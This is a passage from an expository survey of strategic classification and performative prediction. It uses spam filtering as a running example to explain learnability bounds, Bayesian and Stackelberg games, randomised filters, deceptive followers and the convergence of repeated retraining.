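Filmus and colleagues also proved that learnability survives if formulas of a certain kind describe both the classifiers and the possible changes. The formulas may use addition, multiplication, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, and phrases such as "there is a y such that". This covers linear and polynomial classifiers, decision trees and neural networks with common activation functions, as well as the usual distance measures. The proof relies on manipulation adding only one more such phrase, because a person gets in if there is a reachable y that the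 classifier accepts. The new formula is therefore of the same kind. On the real line, a fixed formula of this kind can describe only sets with a limited number of separate pieces. The classifiers in the counterexample need more and more pieces as n grows, so no single formula covers them all.

If a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to

(k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε,

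where k is now the number of parameters in the classifier and K is a constant that depends on the formulas. In general, the proof gives no way to calculate K. For formulas with only polynomials and no "there is", Filmus and colleagues give an explicit bound on the strategic VC dimension that grows like k² times the number of features. A linear classifier has one more parameter than it has features, so this bound grows with the cube of the number of features. Sundaram and colleagues' result for linear classifiers grows only in proportion to the number of features. The new theorem covers far more classifiers but is a poor guide to how much data a particular filter needs.

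These learnability results all assume that manipulation leaves the deserved label unchanged. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that if people really improve, a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees learnability.

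## Filters that do not know the spammer's costs

Almost all the methods so far rely on knowing what a change costs the other side, or at least which changes are possible. An email provider is unlikely to know either. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate the manipulation cost ρ from old mail, and Hardt and colleagues set their cost table for Apontador by hand. A wrong value can do more harm than ignoring manipulation, as in the insurance example.

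### A prior over costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, let the learner express its uncertainty as a prior, a probability distribution over the costs that the data generator might have. Brückner and Scheffer were among the co-authors. With squared losses, as in the insurance game, the data generator minimises

Σ cᵢ(w·x̂ᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

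where cᵢ measures how much sender i cares about getting the prediction zᵢ. Doubling cᵢ has the same effect on the sender as halving γ. The data generator knows these weights and the learner knows only the prior.

A strategy for the data generator is therefore a rule σ that gives the altered data for every possible c. The weights w and the rule σ form a Bayesian equilibrium if σ(c) is the data generator's best response to w for each c, and w minimises the learner's expected cost E[θ₁(w, σ(c))] over the prior. If the prior assigns probability 1 to one value of c, the Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In both equilibria, the learner takes σ as given.

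In the insurance example with x = 2, y = 0.8, z = 0 and no regulariser, c is now equally likely to be 1 or 1/4. An insurer who is sure that c = 1 picks a weight of 0.5, and one who is sure that c = 1/4 picks 0.417. The Bayesian game has an equilibrium at 0.446, where the prediction is 0.74 for one type of customer and 0.85 for the other. The average squared error there is 0.0028, compared with 0.0100 at 0.5 and 0.0040 at 0.417. But an insurer who treats the average, c = 0.625, as the true value picks 0.451 and has an error of 0.0030, which is almost as good.

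The full prior matters more when the costs are very uncertain. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, tested this on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. They trained on 500 emails and tested on 500 others, which simulated senders had altered according to costs drawn from the prior. Ridge regression and a Nash filter that used the average cost did fairly well when the prior had low variance and badly when it had high variance. A new algorithm for the Bayesian game had the lowest errors, beating the algorithm of Großhans and colleagues, which approximates the sender's response and has no guarantee of converging. Guo and colleagues also used that older method to compute the Nash filter, so some of the Nash filter's disadvantage may come from the approximation. The Bayesian learner was also given the correct prior, which a provider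 would have to guess.

When the learner moves first, the model is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the leader does not know which of several types of follower it faces. In the word-or-link game, suppose that with probability p, the spammer's loss from sending disguised mail against the link filter is 3 instead of 6. This type of spammer disguises its words against either filter, so the learner's expected loss with the link filter is 3(1 − p) + 5p = 3 + 2p. Its loss with the word filter is 4 against both types, so it should commit to the link filter only if p is below one half. In larger games, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, as Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) point out in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*.

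Zhou and colleagues also describe a less demanding precaution from their earlier work, in which they trained support vector machines against two imagined attackers. One could change a message in any way, and the other had to keep it useful. The filter trained against the unlimited attacker lost accuracy when the real attacks were mild, while the filter trained against the limited one did well whether the attacks were mild or severe.

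### Stackelberg regret

A provider that handles mail every day can also learn from how senders respond. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner who deploys a linear classifier in each round. One agent then arrives and may alter their features in response. The learner sees only the altered features and does not know the original ones or what the agent wants, both of which can vary widely between agents.

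To judge such a learner, we need something to compare it with. Let rₜ(w) be the message that sender t submits when the filter is w, and let ℓ be the learner's loss. The Stackelberg regret after T rounds is

Σ ℓ(wₜ, rₜ(wₜ)) − min over w of Σ ℓ(w, rₜ(w)).

The first sum is the loss the learner actually had. The second is the loss of the best fixed filter if every sender had responded to that filter. The ordinary regret of online learning, also called external regret, keeps the messages as they were:

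Σ ℓ(wₜ, rₜ(wₜ)) − min over w of Σ ℓ(w, rₜ(wₜ)).

A learner does well by either measure if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Stackelberg regret and ordinary regret can favour different filters. In the word-or-link game, a learner who always uses the link filter receives plain mail and loses 3 per round. Its Stackelberg regret is zero, because the spammer would have responded to the word filter with disguised mail, for a loss of 4. But the word filter would have lost 1 on the plain mail that arrived, so the learner's ordinary regret is 2 per round. A learner who always uses the word filter has no ordinary regret, since the link filter would have lost 5 on the same disguised mail, but its Stackelberg regret is 1 per round.

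*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) shows that the same conflict arises when linear spam filters are judged by how many errors they make. The paper's example has two filters, A and B, and four kinds of email. The table gives the share of emails that each filter gets wrong.

| | Mail that senders write for filter A | Mail that senders write for filter B |
|---|---|---|
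| Filter A | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Filter B | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Spam makes up 20% of the mail and gets past whichever filter is in use. Filter A is the better choice because filter B also blocks a rare kind of legitimate message. But three quarters of the mail is a legitimate message that B passes as it is and A passes only after a small change. Senders don't make that change when B is in use, so A would block all these messages in an archive of mail written for B. In an archive of mail written for A, B looks excellent because none of the spam targets B.

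Over 10,000 emails, a learner who always uses A has an ordinary regret of 1,500 errors and no Stackelberg regret. One who always uses B has no ordinary regret and a Stackelberg regret of 500 errors. Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can keep both regrets low in this example. Standard online learning algorithms guarantee low ordinary regret, so they would lead the learner to the worse filter.

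### Learning without seeing the original message

Low Stackelberg regret is easier to achieve if the learner's loss is still a convex function of the weights after senders have responded. Dong and colleagues find conditions on the senders' costs that guarantee this convexity, and give an efficient algorithm whose average Stackelberg regret tends to zero.

The linear version of Brückner and Scheffer's game shows how such convexity can arise. Take a spam message with one feature, x = 1, and ρ = 4. After the sender's response, it scores w − w²/4, and its hinge loss is 1 − w + w²/4, which is convex. A learner who tries a weight of 1 has a loss of 0.25, and with a weight of 1.2 the loss is 0.16. These two losses are enough to tell the learner to increase the weight, without knowing ρ or the original message. For a legitimate message that its sender changes in the same way, the loss is 1 + w −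 w²/4, which is not convex, and a solver could keep increasing a weight that should be small. Convexity is thus more plausible if legitimate senders don't change their mail in response to the filter.

Chen and colleagues do not require convexity, and they measure loss by the number of misclassified messages. They assume only that a sender can move a message by at most a distance δ, that the change does not turn spam into legitimate mail, and that senders consider only the current round. The learner knows δ and finds out afterwards whether each message was spam.

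These assumptions let the learner work out how filters it never used would have performed. Suppose a filter blocks messages with more than a certain share of suspicious words, and no sender can change that share by more than 5 percentage points. If a spam message arrives with a share of 30%, the spammer's original version had between 25% and 35%, so under a different threshold the message would have arrived with between 20% and 40%. A threshold of 45% would certainly have let it through, and one of 15% would have blocked it. The outcome is uncertain only for other thresholds between 20% and 40%.

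With more features, each filter is a point in the space of possible weights. Each message cuts this space with two parallel planes. Filters on one side would certainly have passed the message, those on the other side would certainly have blocked it, and it is uncertain what those in the strip between the planes would have done. As more messages arrive, the planes divide the space into smaller regions. All filters in a region have the same record, so the algorithm, called Grinder, needs only one estimate per region. In each round, it draws a region at random, favouring those with low estimated losses, and then draws a filter from that region.

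Grinder's Stackelberg regret after T rounds is at most proportional to

√(T · log(TV) · log V),

where V is the volume of the whole space divided by that of the smallest region. If V stays moderate, the average regret per message shrinks roughly like 1/√T. But V depends on the messages. In the worst case, the regions become so small that the bound grows in proportion to T and guarantees nothing, as Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) note in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*.

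Learning also gets much slower if the follower has a long memory. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, consider a follower who responds to the average of the leader's past actions. Suppose the learner has used the word filter for 1,000 days and wants to know how the spammer would respond to the link filter. The spammer sends plain mail only once the word filter's share of all past days falls below 40%, so the learner would have to use the link filter for more than 1,500 days before seeing any change. In general, the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment against such a follower can grow exponentially with the number of the follower's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore look for a local equilibrium, a commitment that no small change would improve much. Their algorithm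 avoids exponential growth with the number of actions, but the time it takes still grows exponentially with the precision required.

### Keeping the filter secret

A learner that does not know how senders will respond could hide the filter to try to stop them from responding well. Lowd and Meek show that a spammer can get around this secrecy by sending test messages, but that doing so takes work.

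Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if the learner can efficiently find a good filter of some type, a spammer who knows the type can efficiently copy it to any desired accuracy. The spammer collects messages along with the filter's decisions and trains on them, just as the learner trained on real mail. The spammer's task is easier in one respect, because at least one filter, the learner's own, fits the collected decisions perfectly, while there may be no filter that separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. In tests on Enron email, copying worked better for support vector machines than for naive Bayes, largely because the support vector machine is the better learning method for both sides.

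Hiding the classifier can also increase the learner's errors. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who must infer a hidden classifier from examples. They define the price of opacity as the resulting increase in error, and give a condition under which it is positive.

In the earlier example with scores, people above 5 deserve acceptance, and a published cut-off of 7 leads to correct decisions for everyone. Suppose the learner hides the cut-off and people think it is 6.5. Deserving people who start below 6.5 raise their scores only to 6.5, and those between 6.5 and 7 leave theirs unchanged. The learner then rejects every deserving person who started between 5 and 7, because their guess was half a point too low.

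More generally, suppose a published classifier is wrong about a share e of people, and hiding it changes the decision for a share E. At most e of those changes can correct an error, and the rest create one, so the error rate rises by at least E − 2e. If the published classifier is wrong about 5% of people and hiding it changes the decision for 20%, the error rate rises by at least 10 percentage points.

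This argument is weaker for spam filters. Secrecy hurts the learner in the example because people who deserve acceptance have to adapt to get it, whereas most legitimate senders never think about the filter. The main exceptions are senders of newsletters and other bulk mail that can look like spam. The provider usually benefits when spammers misjudge the filter.

### Drawing the filter at random

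A learner can publish its method and still leave the spammer uncertain by choosing at random between several filters for each message. Vorobeychik and Li analyse this for two filters that disagree on a share Δ of messages. The learner uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise. The spammer does best by copying the filter the learner uses more often, and the copy's error rate is Δ · min{p, 1 − p}.

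The best choice of p depends on the kind of attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs to get one particular message through and designs it to beat one of the two filters. The message always gets through if the learner uses that filter, and gets through with probability 1 − Δ if the learner uses the other. An attack on the first filter therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and an attack on the second with probability 1 − pΔ. The learner does best when these are equal, so it should use each filter half the time, even if one is much more accurate than the other. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

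This protection is weak if both filters are accurate, because accurate filters rarely disagree. If their error rates are 4% and 2%, Δ is at most 6%, so the attack succeeds at least 97% of the time. In the Enron tests, Vorobeychik and Li split the features between two filters and chose between them at random. This made copying much less accurate when the filters were trained on few emails, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew.

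An indiscriminate attack affects a fraction f of messages whichever filter the learner uses. In the simplest version of the model, the learner's error rate is f plus (1 − f) times the average error rate of the filters it uses, so it should normally always use the more accurate filter. It should randomise only if this draws the attacker towards a filter that is much harder to manipulate. Vorobeychik and Li think spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack, while spear phishing, which aims at particular people, is closer to a targeted one.

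But their attacker always attacks and only chooses which filter to attack, so the model leaves out deterrence. In the word-or-link game, using the word filter for just under 40% of the mail was the best policy because it made disguising words unprofitable. The lottery also helps when the learner is unsure of the spammer's costs. If p is again the probability that the spammer always disguises its words, the lottery's expected loss is about 2.2 + 2.4p. This beats the word filter's loss of 4 when p is below 75%, whereas the link filter alone beats it only when p is below 50%.

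In the lottery, the spammer responds before seeing the draw. Hutton and colleagues study the opposite order, in which the agent responds after the learner draws a classifier and reveals it. They chose this order because of a 2023 result by Ahmadi and colleagues. If agents know only the probabilities, the learner's Stackelberg regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but if they see the draw, the average regret can shrink to zero.

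Hiding the draw can also hurt people who should be accepted. Suppose a deserving applicant can meet either of two requirements but not both, and each classifier checks one of them. If the applicant sees which classifier the learner drew, they meet the right requirement and the learner accepts them. If they know only that the odds are even, they have to guess, and the learner rejects half of these applicants. This problem does not arise in the word-or-link game because all the mail comes from a spammer.

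When agents respond after the draw, choosing at random helps the learner collect information. Like Cohen and colleagues, Hutton and colleagues use a known graph to represent the possible changes. Their learner also accepts everyone to see the original features, but only in occasional rounds. It can then work out how every other classifier would have done.

Their simplest algorithm applies when one of n classifiers is perfect. In each of T rounds, with probability √(log n / T), it accepts whoever arrives and then discards every classifier that would have made an error. Otherwise, it picks one of the remaining classifiers at random. This pick is probably right if few of them would misjudge the current person, and if many would, accepting that person unchecked eliminates many classifiers at once. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 rounds, a spam filter using this algorithm would deliver about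 one message in 38 unchecked.

In the harder case, where no classifier is perfect, Hutton and colleagues reduced the bound on Stackelberg regret from the order of T^(3/4) log^(1/4)(Tn) to √(T log n), the same as in online learning without manipulation. With the same numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 2,000 errors to about 260. In general, the learner can achieve the smaller bound only if it can use classifiers outside the original n, such as the one that accepts everyone.

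Randomisation helps the learner only for a limited number of rounds. Let d be the number of errors that the best learner could be forced to make without manipulation, and suppose each person has at most k possible changes to choose from. Hutton and colleagues prove that after about dk² rounds, any learner, randomised or not, can be forced to make a number of errors proportional to dk, even if a perfect classifier exists.

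### A spammer who knows that the learner is watching

Chen and colleagues assume that senders care only about the current round. A spammer who plans ahead may respond badly on purpose so that the learner misestimates the spammer's costs.

In the word-or-link game, the spammer prefers the word filter because its loss is 2 under that filter and 4 under the link filter. Suppose the learner tries both filters before choosing one. During the link filter's trial, the spammer sends disguised mail, although plain mail would give it a smaller loss. The learner sees a loss of 5, compares it with the word filter's 4, and commits to the word filter. Each round of pretending adds 2 to the spammer's loss compared with an honest response, and each later round under the word filter saves it 2, so the spammer recovers the loss from one round of pretending in one later round.

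*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gain can be far larger. In its example, the leader chooses between two rows, possibly at random, and the follower chooses between two columns. The leader earns 1 if the players choose the first row and the first column, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns α from the second column whichever row the leader plays. From the first column, it earns 1 if the leader plays the second row and 0 if the leader plays the first.

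If the leader plays the first row with probability x, the first column is worth 1 − x to the follower. The follower chooses it as long as 1 − x is at least α, so the leader sets x = 1 − α. If α is 0.1, the leader plays the first row 90% of the time and earns 0.9 on average, while the follower earns 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if α were 0.9, switching to the second column whenever x exceeds 0.1, the leader learns to play the first row only 10% of the time. The leader's payoff then falls to 0.1 and the follower's rises to 0.9. As the true α approaches zero, the factor by which the follower can increase its payoff grows without limit.

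Erratic responses might reveal the follower's deception, because no set of payoffs could explain them. The follower therefore picks a false set of payoffs and responds consistently with it. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always compute, in polynomial time, the best payoffs to imitate. It can also choose payoffs that leave the leader only one optimal commitment, at an arbitrarily small loss.

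No pretence by the spammer can push the leader's payoff below what the leader could guarantee against any follower, so deception takes away only what the leader would have gained from knowing the spammer's costs. In the word-or-link game, the word filter never loses more than 4, which is exactly what the deceived learner loses.

Spammers would find this kind of deception difficult to organise. A spammer would need to know the learner's losses well enough to choose a convincing pretence, and send enough of the mail to affect what the learner observes. With thousands of independent spammers, each would bear the losses from its own badly chosen disguises, while all would benefit from the weaker filter. Each would therefore prefer to leave the pretending to others. A provider that faces one large spam operation, or a few that cooperate, has more reason to doubt what it learns from their behaviour.

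## Filters that keep retraining, and who then leads

A provider can also retrain its filter on whatever mail arrives, deploy it, and repeat the process later, without estimating spammers' costs or deliberately trying out filters. In the earlier tests, retraining restored Lowd and Meek's filters against a spammer who kept using an old word list, but the learner's payoff in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game alternated between two values.

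In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is performative because saying it makes the promise.

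### Data that depend on the deployed model

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, such as the weights of a filter, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that arrive once the model is in use. For a spam filter, D(θ) is the mail people send when they face the filter θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

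The map D replaces the cost functions in the earlier models. It covers any reason the data might change, and the learner can retrain without knowing the map. But the map has to stay fixed. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, the environment in this model has no memory and reacts to each deployment as if it were the first. Spammers who get better software between two releases of a filter violate this assumption.

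Retraining replaces θₜ with the model that fits the data from D(θₜ) best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Suppose the learner predicts a single number θ, and the data then have a mean of 10 + 0.5θ. With squared error, the best prediction is the mean. If the learner starts at 0, the mean is 10, so it moves to 10. The mean then rises to 15, so the learner moves to 15, then to 17.5, and so on towards 20, where the prediction equals the mean.

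With a slope of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions are 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing without limit. A prediction of −20 would match its own data, since 10 + 1.5 × (−20) = −20, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it. With a slope of −1, the predictions alternate between 0 and 10 forever, although a prediction of 5 would match its own data.

### Stable models and optimal models

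Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. When the data come from people who best-respond to the model, the optimal model is the learner's Stackelberg commitment, while a stable model and the responses to it form a Nash equilibrium.

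In the example with a slope of 0.5, the prediction 20 is both stable and optimal. Stable and optimal predictions usually differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same calculation applies to a very risky loan. Suppose a borrower defaults with probability 0.6 + 0.2f when the bank predicts a default probability of f. The stable prediction is 0.75, because the borrower then defaults with probability 0.75. But the bank's expected squared error is 0.6 − f + 0.6f², which is lowest at f = 0.83, where the true probability is only 0.77. By exaggerating the risk, the bank makes default more likely and the outcome less uncertain, which reduces its error from 0.188 to 0.183. So a performatively optimal model can give inaccurate probabilities for the data it helps produce, and it can be worse for the people whose outcomes it predicts.

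In the word-or-link game, retraining always ends with the word filter, because it fits both plain and disguised mail better than the link filter does. The word filter is the only stable filter, with a loss of 4. The link filter is optimal, with a loss of 3, but a learner has to stop retraining to keep it.

A learner can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining once. To check whether it is optimal, the learner must compare it with every other model, each on the data that would result from deploying that model. The survey gives this as a reason optimal models are usually much harder to find.

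### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, the distribution moves by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
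- β is the smoothness of the loss. The gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β when either θ or a data point moves by 1.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. In every direction, the loss curves upwards at least as much as (γ/2)‖θ‖² does.

If two learners start from different models and each retrains once, the distance between their models shrinks at least by the factor εβ/γ. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

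ε < γ/β.

In the mean example with loss (z − θ)²/2, β and γ are both 1, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. With a slope of 0.5, the distance from the stable prediction halves each round, from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5.

None of the conditions can be dropped. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining never converges on some problems, such as the one with a slope of −1. Strong convexity is necessary even if people hardly react. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data are y = εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the learner minimizes the loss by moving to −1. Then y is negative, and the learner moves to 1. The model jumps between the two extremes however small ε is, because without curvature in the loss, a tiny change in the data can cause the largest possible change in the model.

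Under similar conditions, a stable model is also close to an optimal one. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by 1, the distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ. For the risky loan, where L = 1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 2, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is about 0.08. The bound does not apply to the word-or-link game, where the learner has only two filters and the spammer switches abruptly from one kind of mail to the other.

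These results assume that the learner sees the whole distribution D(θₜ) in each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on finite samples also gets close to the stable model if ε is below γ/(2β), but the number of examples their proof requires per round grows exponentially with the number of features.

A learner can increase γ by adding a larger penalty on the size of the parameters, which makes retraining more stable but also changes where it ends. In the example with a slope of 1.5, a penalty of θ²/2 halves each new prediction, so the sequence becomes 0, 5, 8.75 and so on, converging to 20. But when the learner predicts 20, the mean of the data is 40.

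### A credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit dataset with 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. A simulated bank used logistic regression to predict default from ten features. Applicants could change three of them, namely their use of existing credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Each applicant wanted a lower predicted risk and faced a squared-distance cost, so the altered features were

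x′ = x − εθ

on these three features, and the other seven stayed the same. This is the response in the linear version of Brückner and Scheffer's game, with ε = 1/ρ. Cheap manipulation therefore means high sensitivity. The convergence condition becomes γρ > β, which resembles the condition λρ ≥ 1 under which the Nash filter is unique.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, the model oscillated at a high ε and ended close to the optimal model at a low ε.

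The guarantee covers just one of the values of ε that Perdomo and colleagues tried for retraining. With the constants in the simulation, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027, and only 0.01 met that condition. At that value, an applicant barely manipulates a feature, changing it by one hundredth of a standard deviation for each unit of weight.

Convergence doesn't always require such small values. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a learner who takes one small step towards the new best fit after each deployment instead of retraining fully. This converged for small ε too, even though none of the values they tried was below the theoretical limit for that method. This kind of learner doesn't have to deploy after every step. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues separate updating a model from deploying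 it, since only deployment changes the data.

As in most of the earlier tests, a formula generated the applicants' responses. It changed the three features by the same amount for every applicant, whether or not they would have repaid the loan.

### How hard it is to find a stable model

Even when retraining fails to converge, a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters stay within a closed and bounded convex set, and the sensitivity is finite. A better method might find it, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding a stable model is in general computationally hard almost as soon as εβ/γ exceeds 1.

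Their examples use a quadratic loss for which retraining turns θ into g(θ), the mean of the data. A stable model is then a fixed point of g, meaning that g(θ) = θ. This equation is easy to solve with one parameter and g(θ) = 10 + 1.5θ. It is still easy with many parameters if g is linear, because it is then a system of linear equations. The problem becomes difficult when the parameters have limits, for instance when each must lie between 0 and 1. A stable model may then have some parameters at their limits, and there are exponentially many combinations to consider.

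Computer scientists use the class PPAD to describe the difficulty of certain search problems that always have a solution. NP-hardness does not suit such problems, as *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains for the search for equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The result depends on the permitted error, t. The problem is hard for values of εβ/γ up to about 1 + t/0.0147, which is 1.07 when t is 0.001. If εβ/γ exceeds 1 by at most a constant multiple of t⁴, a fast algorithm exists, although plain retraining may fail.

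The claim that the hard cases have no fast method assumes that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, the problems in PPAD would be easy too. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The PPAD result does not use the exponential time hypothesis, which many other hardness results depended on and which was refuted in October, according to the same blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

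Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't need this assumption and is closer to a provider's situation. Suppose a learner doesn't know the map D and can only deploy a model, retrain on the data that arrive and look at the result. In the worst case, the number of such trials it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if εβ/γ is only slightly above 1 and the learner accepts a fixed error.

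Spam filtering may be easier than these worst cases, because senders who minimise a cost do not react in arbitrary ways. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard strategic classification game of Hardt and colleagues, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it is easier. They did show that local search can be hard in that game when the learner commits to a classifier first. Finding a classifier that the learner cannot improve by changing the decision on any single input is PLS-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of local search problems that researchers believe has no general fast algorithm.

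### Slow learners lead and fast learners follow

In describing repeated retraining, Perdomo and colleagues assume that people have fully adapted to each model before the learner retrains. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* and argue that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates.

If a spam filter stays in place for many months, the provider leads, as in Brückner's example of a company that releases a filter at regular intervals. Now suppose the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week. The filter a spammer sees on Monday morning is replaced by Monday afternoon, so the week's profit depends on how the provider's next filters treat the new emails. A sensible spammer therefore chooses emails with the retrained filter in mind. The spammers now lead,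 and the provider best-responds to them.

Some people already behave this way towards fast algorithms. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back.

In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the slower side makes one update per period and the faster side makes many. The agents, who are the people the learner classifies, need not know the learner's losses. They only have to learn well enough that, over time, their average payoff is as good as that of the best fixed choice, given how the learner would react to it. If they do, and the learner is much faster, both sides' average losses approach those of the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the agents lead.

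A slow learner can reach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads by trial and error. In each period, it changes the weights slightly in a random direction, deploys the result and waits for the agents to adapt. It then observes the loss and moves the weights away from that direction, taking a larger step if the loss was high. Like the algorithm of Dong and colleagues, this method requires the learner's loss after the agents respond to be a convex function of the weights.

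The learner's average excess loss per period is at most proportional to √d / T^(1/4), where d is the number of weights and T is the number of periods. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many periods. If each filter stays in place for three months, 16 periods last four years. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for Lowd and Meek's filters, which have 290,000 features, falls below 1 only after 84 billion periods. The method may do better than the bound, but learning to lead is slow because each trial has to last long enough for people to respond.

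### Why both sides may prefer the agents to lead

In the word-or-link game, the provider should retrain slowly. If it retrains every few hours, the spammer leads. The provider then uses the word filter whatever mail the spammer sends, so the spammer sends disguised mail, and the provider gives up what it would have gained by committing to the link filter.

Zrnic and colleagues found the opposite for logistic regression. In their model, people with label 1 deserve acceptance and never change their features. Those with label 0 all change theirs by the same vector μ, of length at most B. Their payoff is μ·θ, the amount this change raises their score. The learner minimises the logistic loss.

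The learner is never worse off as the follower in this setting. It could still use the weights it would have committed to as the leader. The agents' best response to those weights is to raise their scores as much as possible, which also harms the learner most. Any other change they make as leaders does no more harm, and the learner can still respond with better weights.

The agents are never worse off as leaders either. When the learner leads, a small change in its weights also changes the direction in which the agents move. This change in direction barely affects their scores, because they were already moving in the direction that raises those scores most. The learner's best commitment is therefore also the best fit to the data that results from it, which makes it stable. If the agents lead with the μ they would choose as followers, the learner responds with the same weights and the agents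 get the same payoff. As leaders, they can also choose a different μ if it gives them a higher payoff.

A small example shows how both sides can gain when the undeserving applicants lead. Half the applicants deserve acceptance and have x = 1. The others start at x = −1 and can raise x by up to 1.5. If the learner leads, the undeserving applicants use the full 1.5 and end up at 0.5. The learner's best weight is then 0.84, which gives them a score of 0.42, and the learner's average loss is 0.64. If the undeserving applicants lead instead and raise x by only 1.35, the feature is better evidence of who deserves acceptance, so the learner increases its weight to 1.30. Their score rises to 0.46, and the learner's loss falls to 0.59.

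Zrnic and colleagues found the same restraint in linear regression, where they calculated both equilibria exactly. If the agents can shift their features by at most 1, it makes no difference who leads. If the limit is 2 and the true weight is 1, the order matters. When the learner leads, it chooses a weight of 0.2, and the agents raise their predictions by 0.4. When the agents lead, they shift their features by only 1, the learner responds with a weight of 0.5, and their predictions rise by 0.5. The learner's loss from manipulation also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

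They also simulated logistic regression with 100 data points over 50,000 periods, with the faster side making 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. With one feature and B = 2, both sides did clearly better when the agents led if 10% or 50% of people deserved acceptance. At 90%, or with B = 1, the two equilibria were the same. A second set of simulations replaced the limit B with a squared-distance penalty for manipulation. Both sides again did better when the agents led, but the difference shrank as the penalty increased, and vanished when the penalty was high and 90% deserved acceptance.

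In Brückner and Scheffer's game, a learner that commits optimally never does worse than it would at a Nash equilibrium. The result is consistent with this finding because Zrnic and colleagues compare leading with following, not with a Nash equilibrium.

Some features of their set-up probably exaggerate the benefit. The model has no constant term, so the learner cannot answer a general rise in scores by raising the threshold. In the linear regression, a constant term would let the learner subtract the agents' shift exactly, and the agents' average prediction would not rise, whoever led. The agents' payoff in the logistic model is also odd, because it counts the increase in their score, not the score itself. In the small example, applicants who raise x by only 1.1 push the learner's weight up to 2.81. Their payoff by this measure is 3.1, compared with 1.26 when the learner leads, but their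 final score is 0.28, lower than before.

Restraint is also as hard to organise as deception, since each of many independent spammers would prefer to use the full 1.5 and let the others hold back. Coordination is possible, as the drivers in the ride-sharing study showed. But a provider that faces many separate spammers is more likely to meet ones who take the current filter as given. It is then in the repeated retraining setting of Perdomo and colleagues, where the process can settle at a stable point or cycle.

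Zrnic and colleagues assume that agents update at a fixed pace and that only the learner can choose how often to act. If both sides can choose their pace and both want to lead, as in the word-or-link game, each has a reason to be slower than the other. Zrnic and colleagues remark that this might prevent any interaction.

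## A field experiment in Kenya, and people who are not spammers

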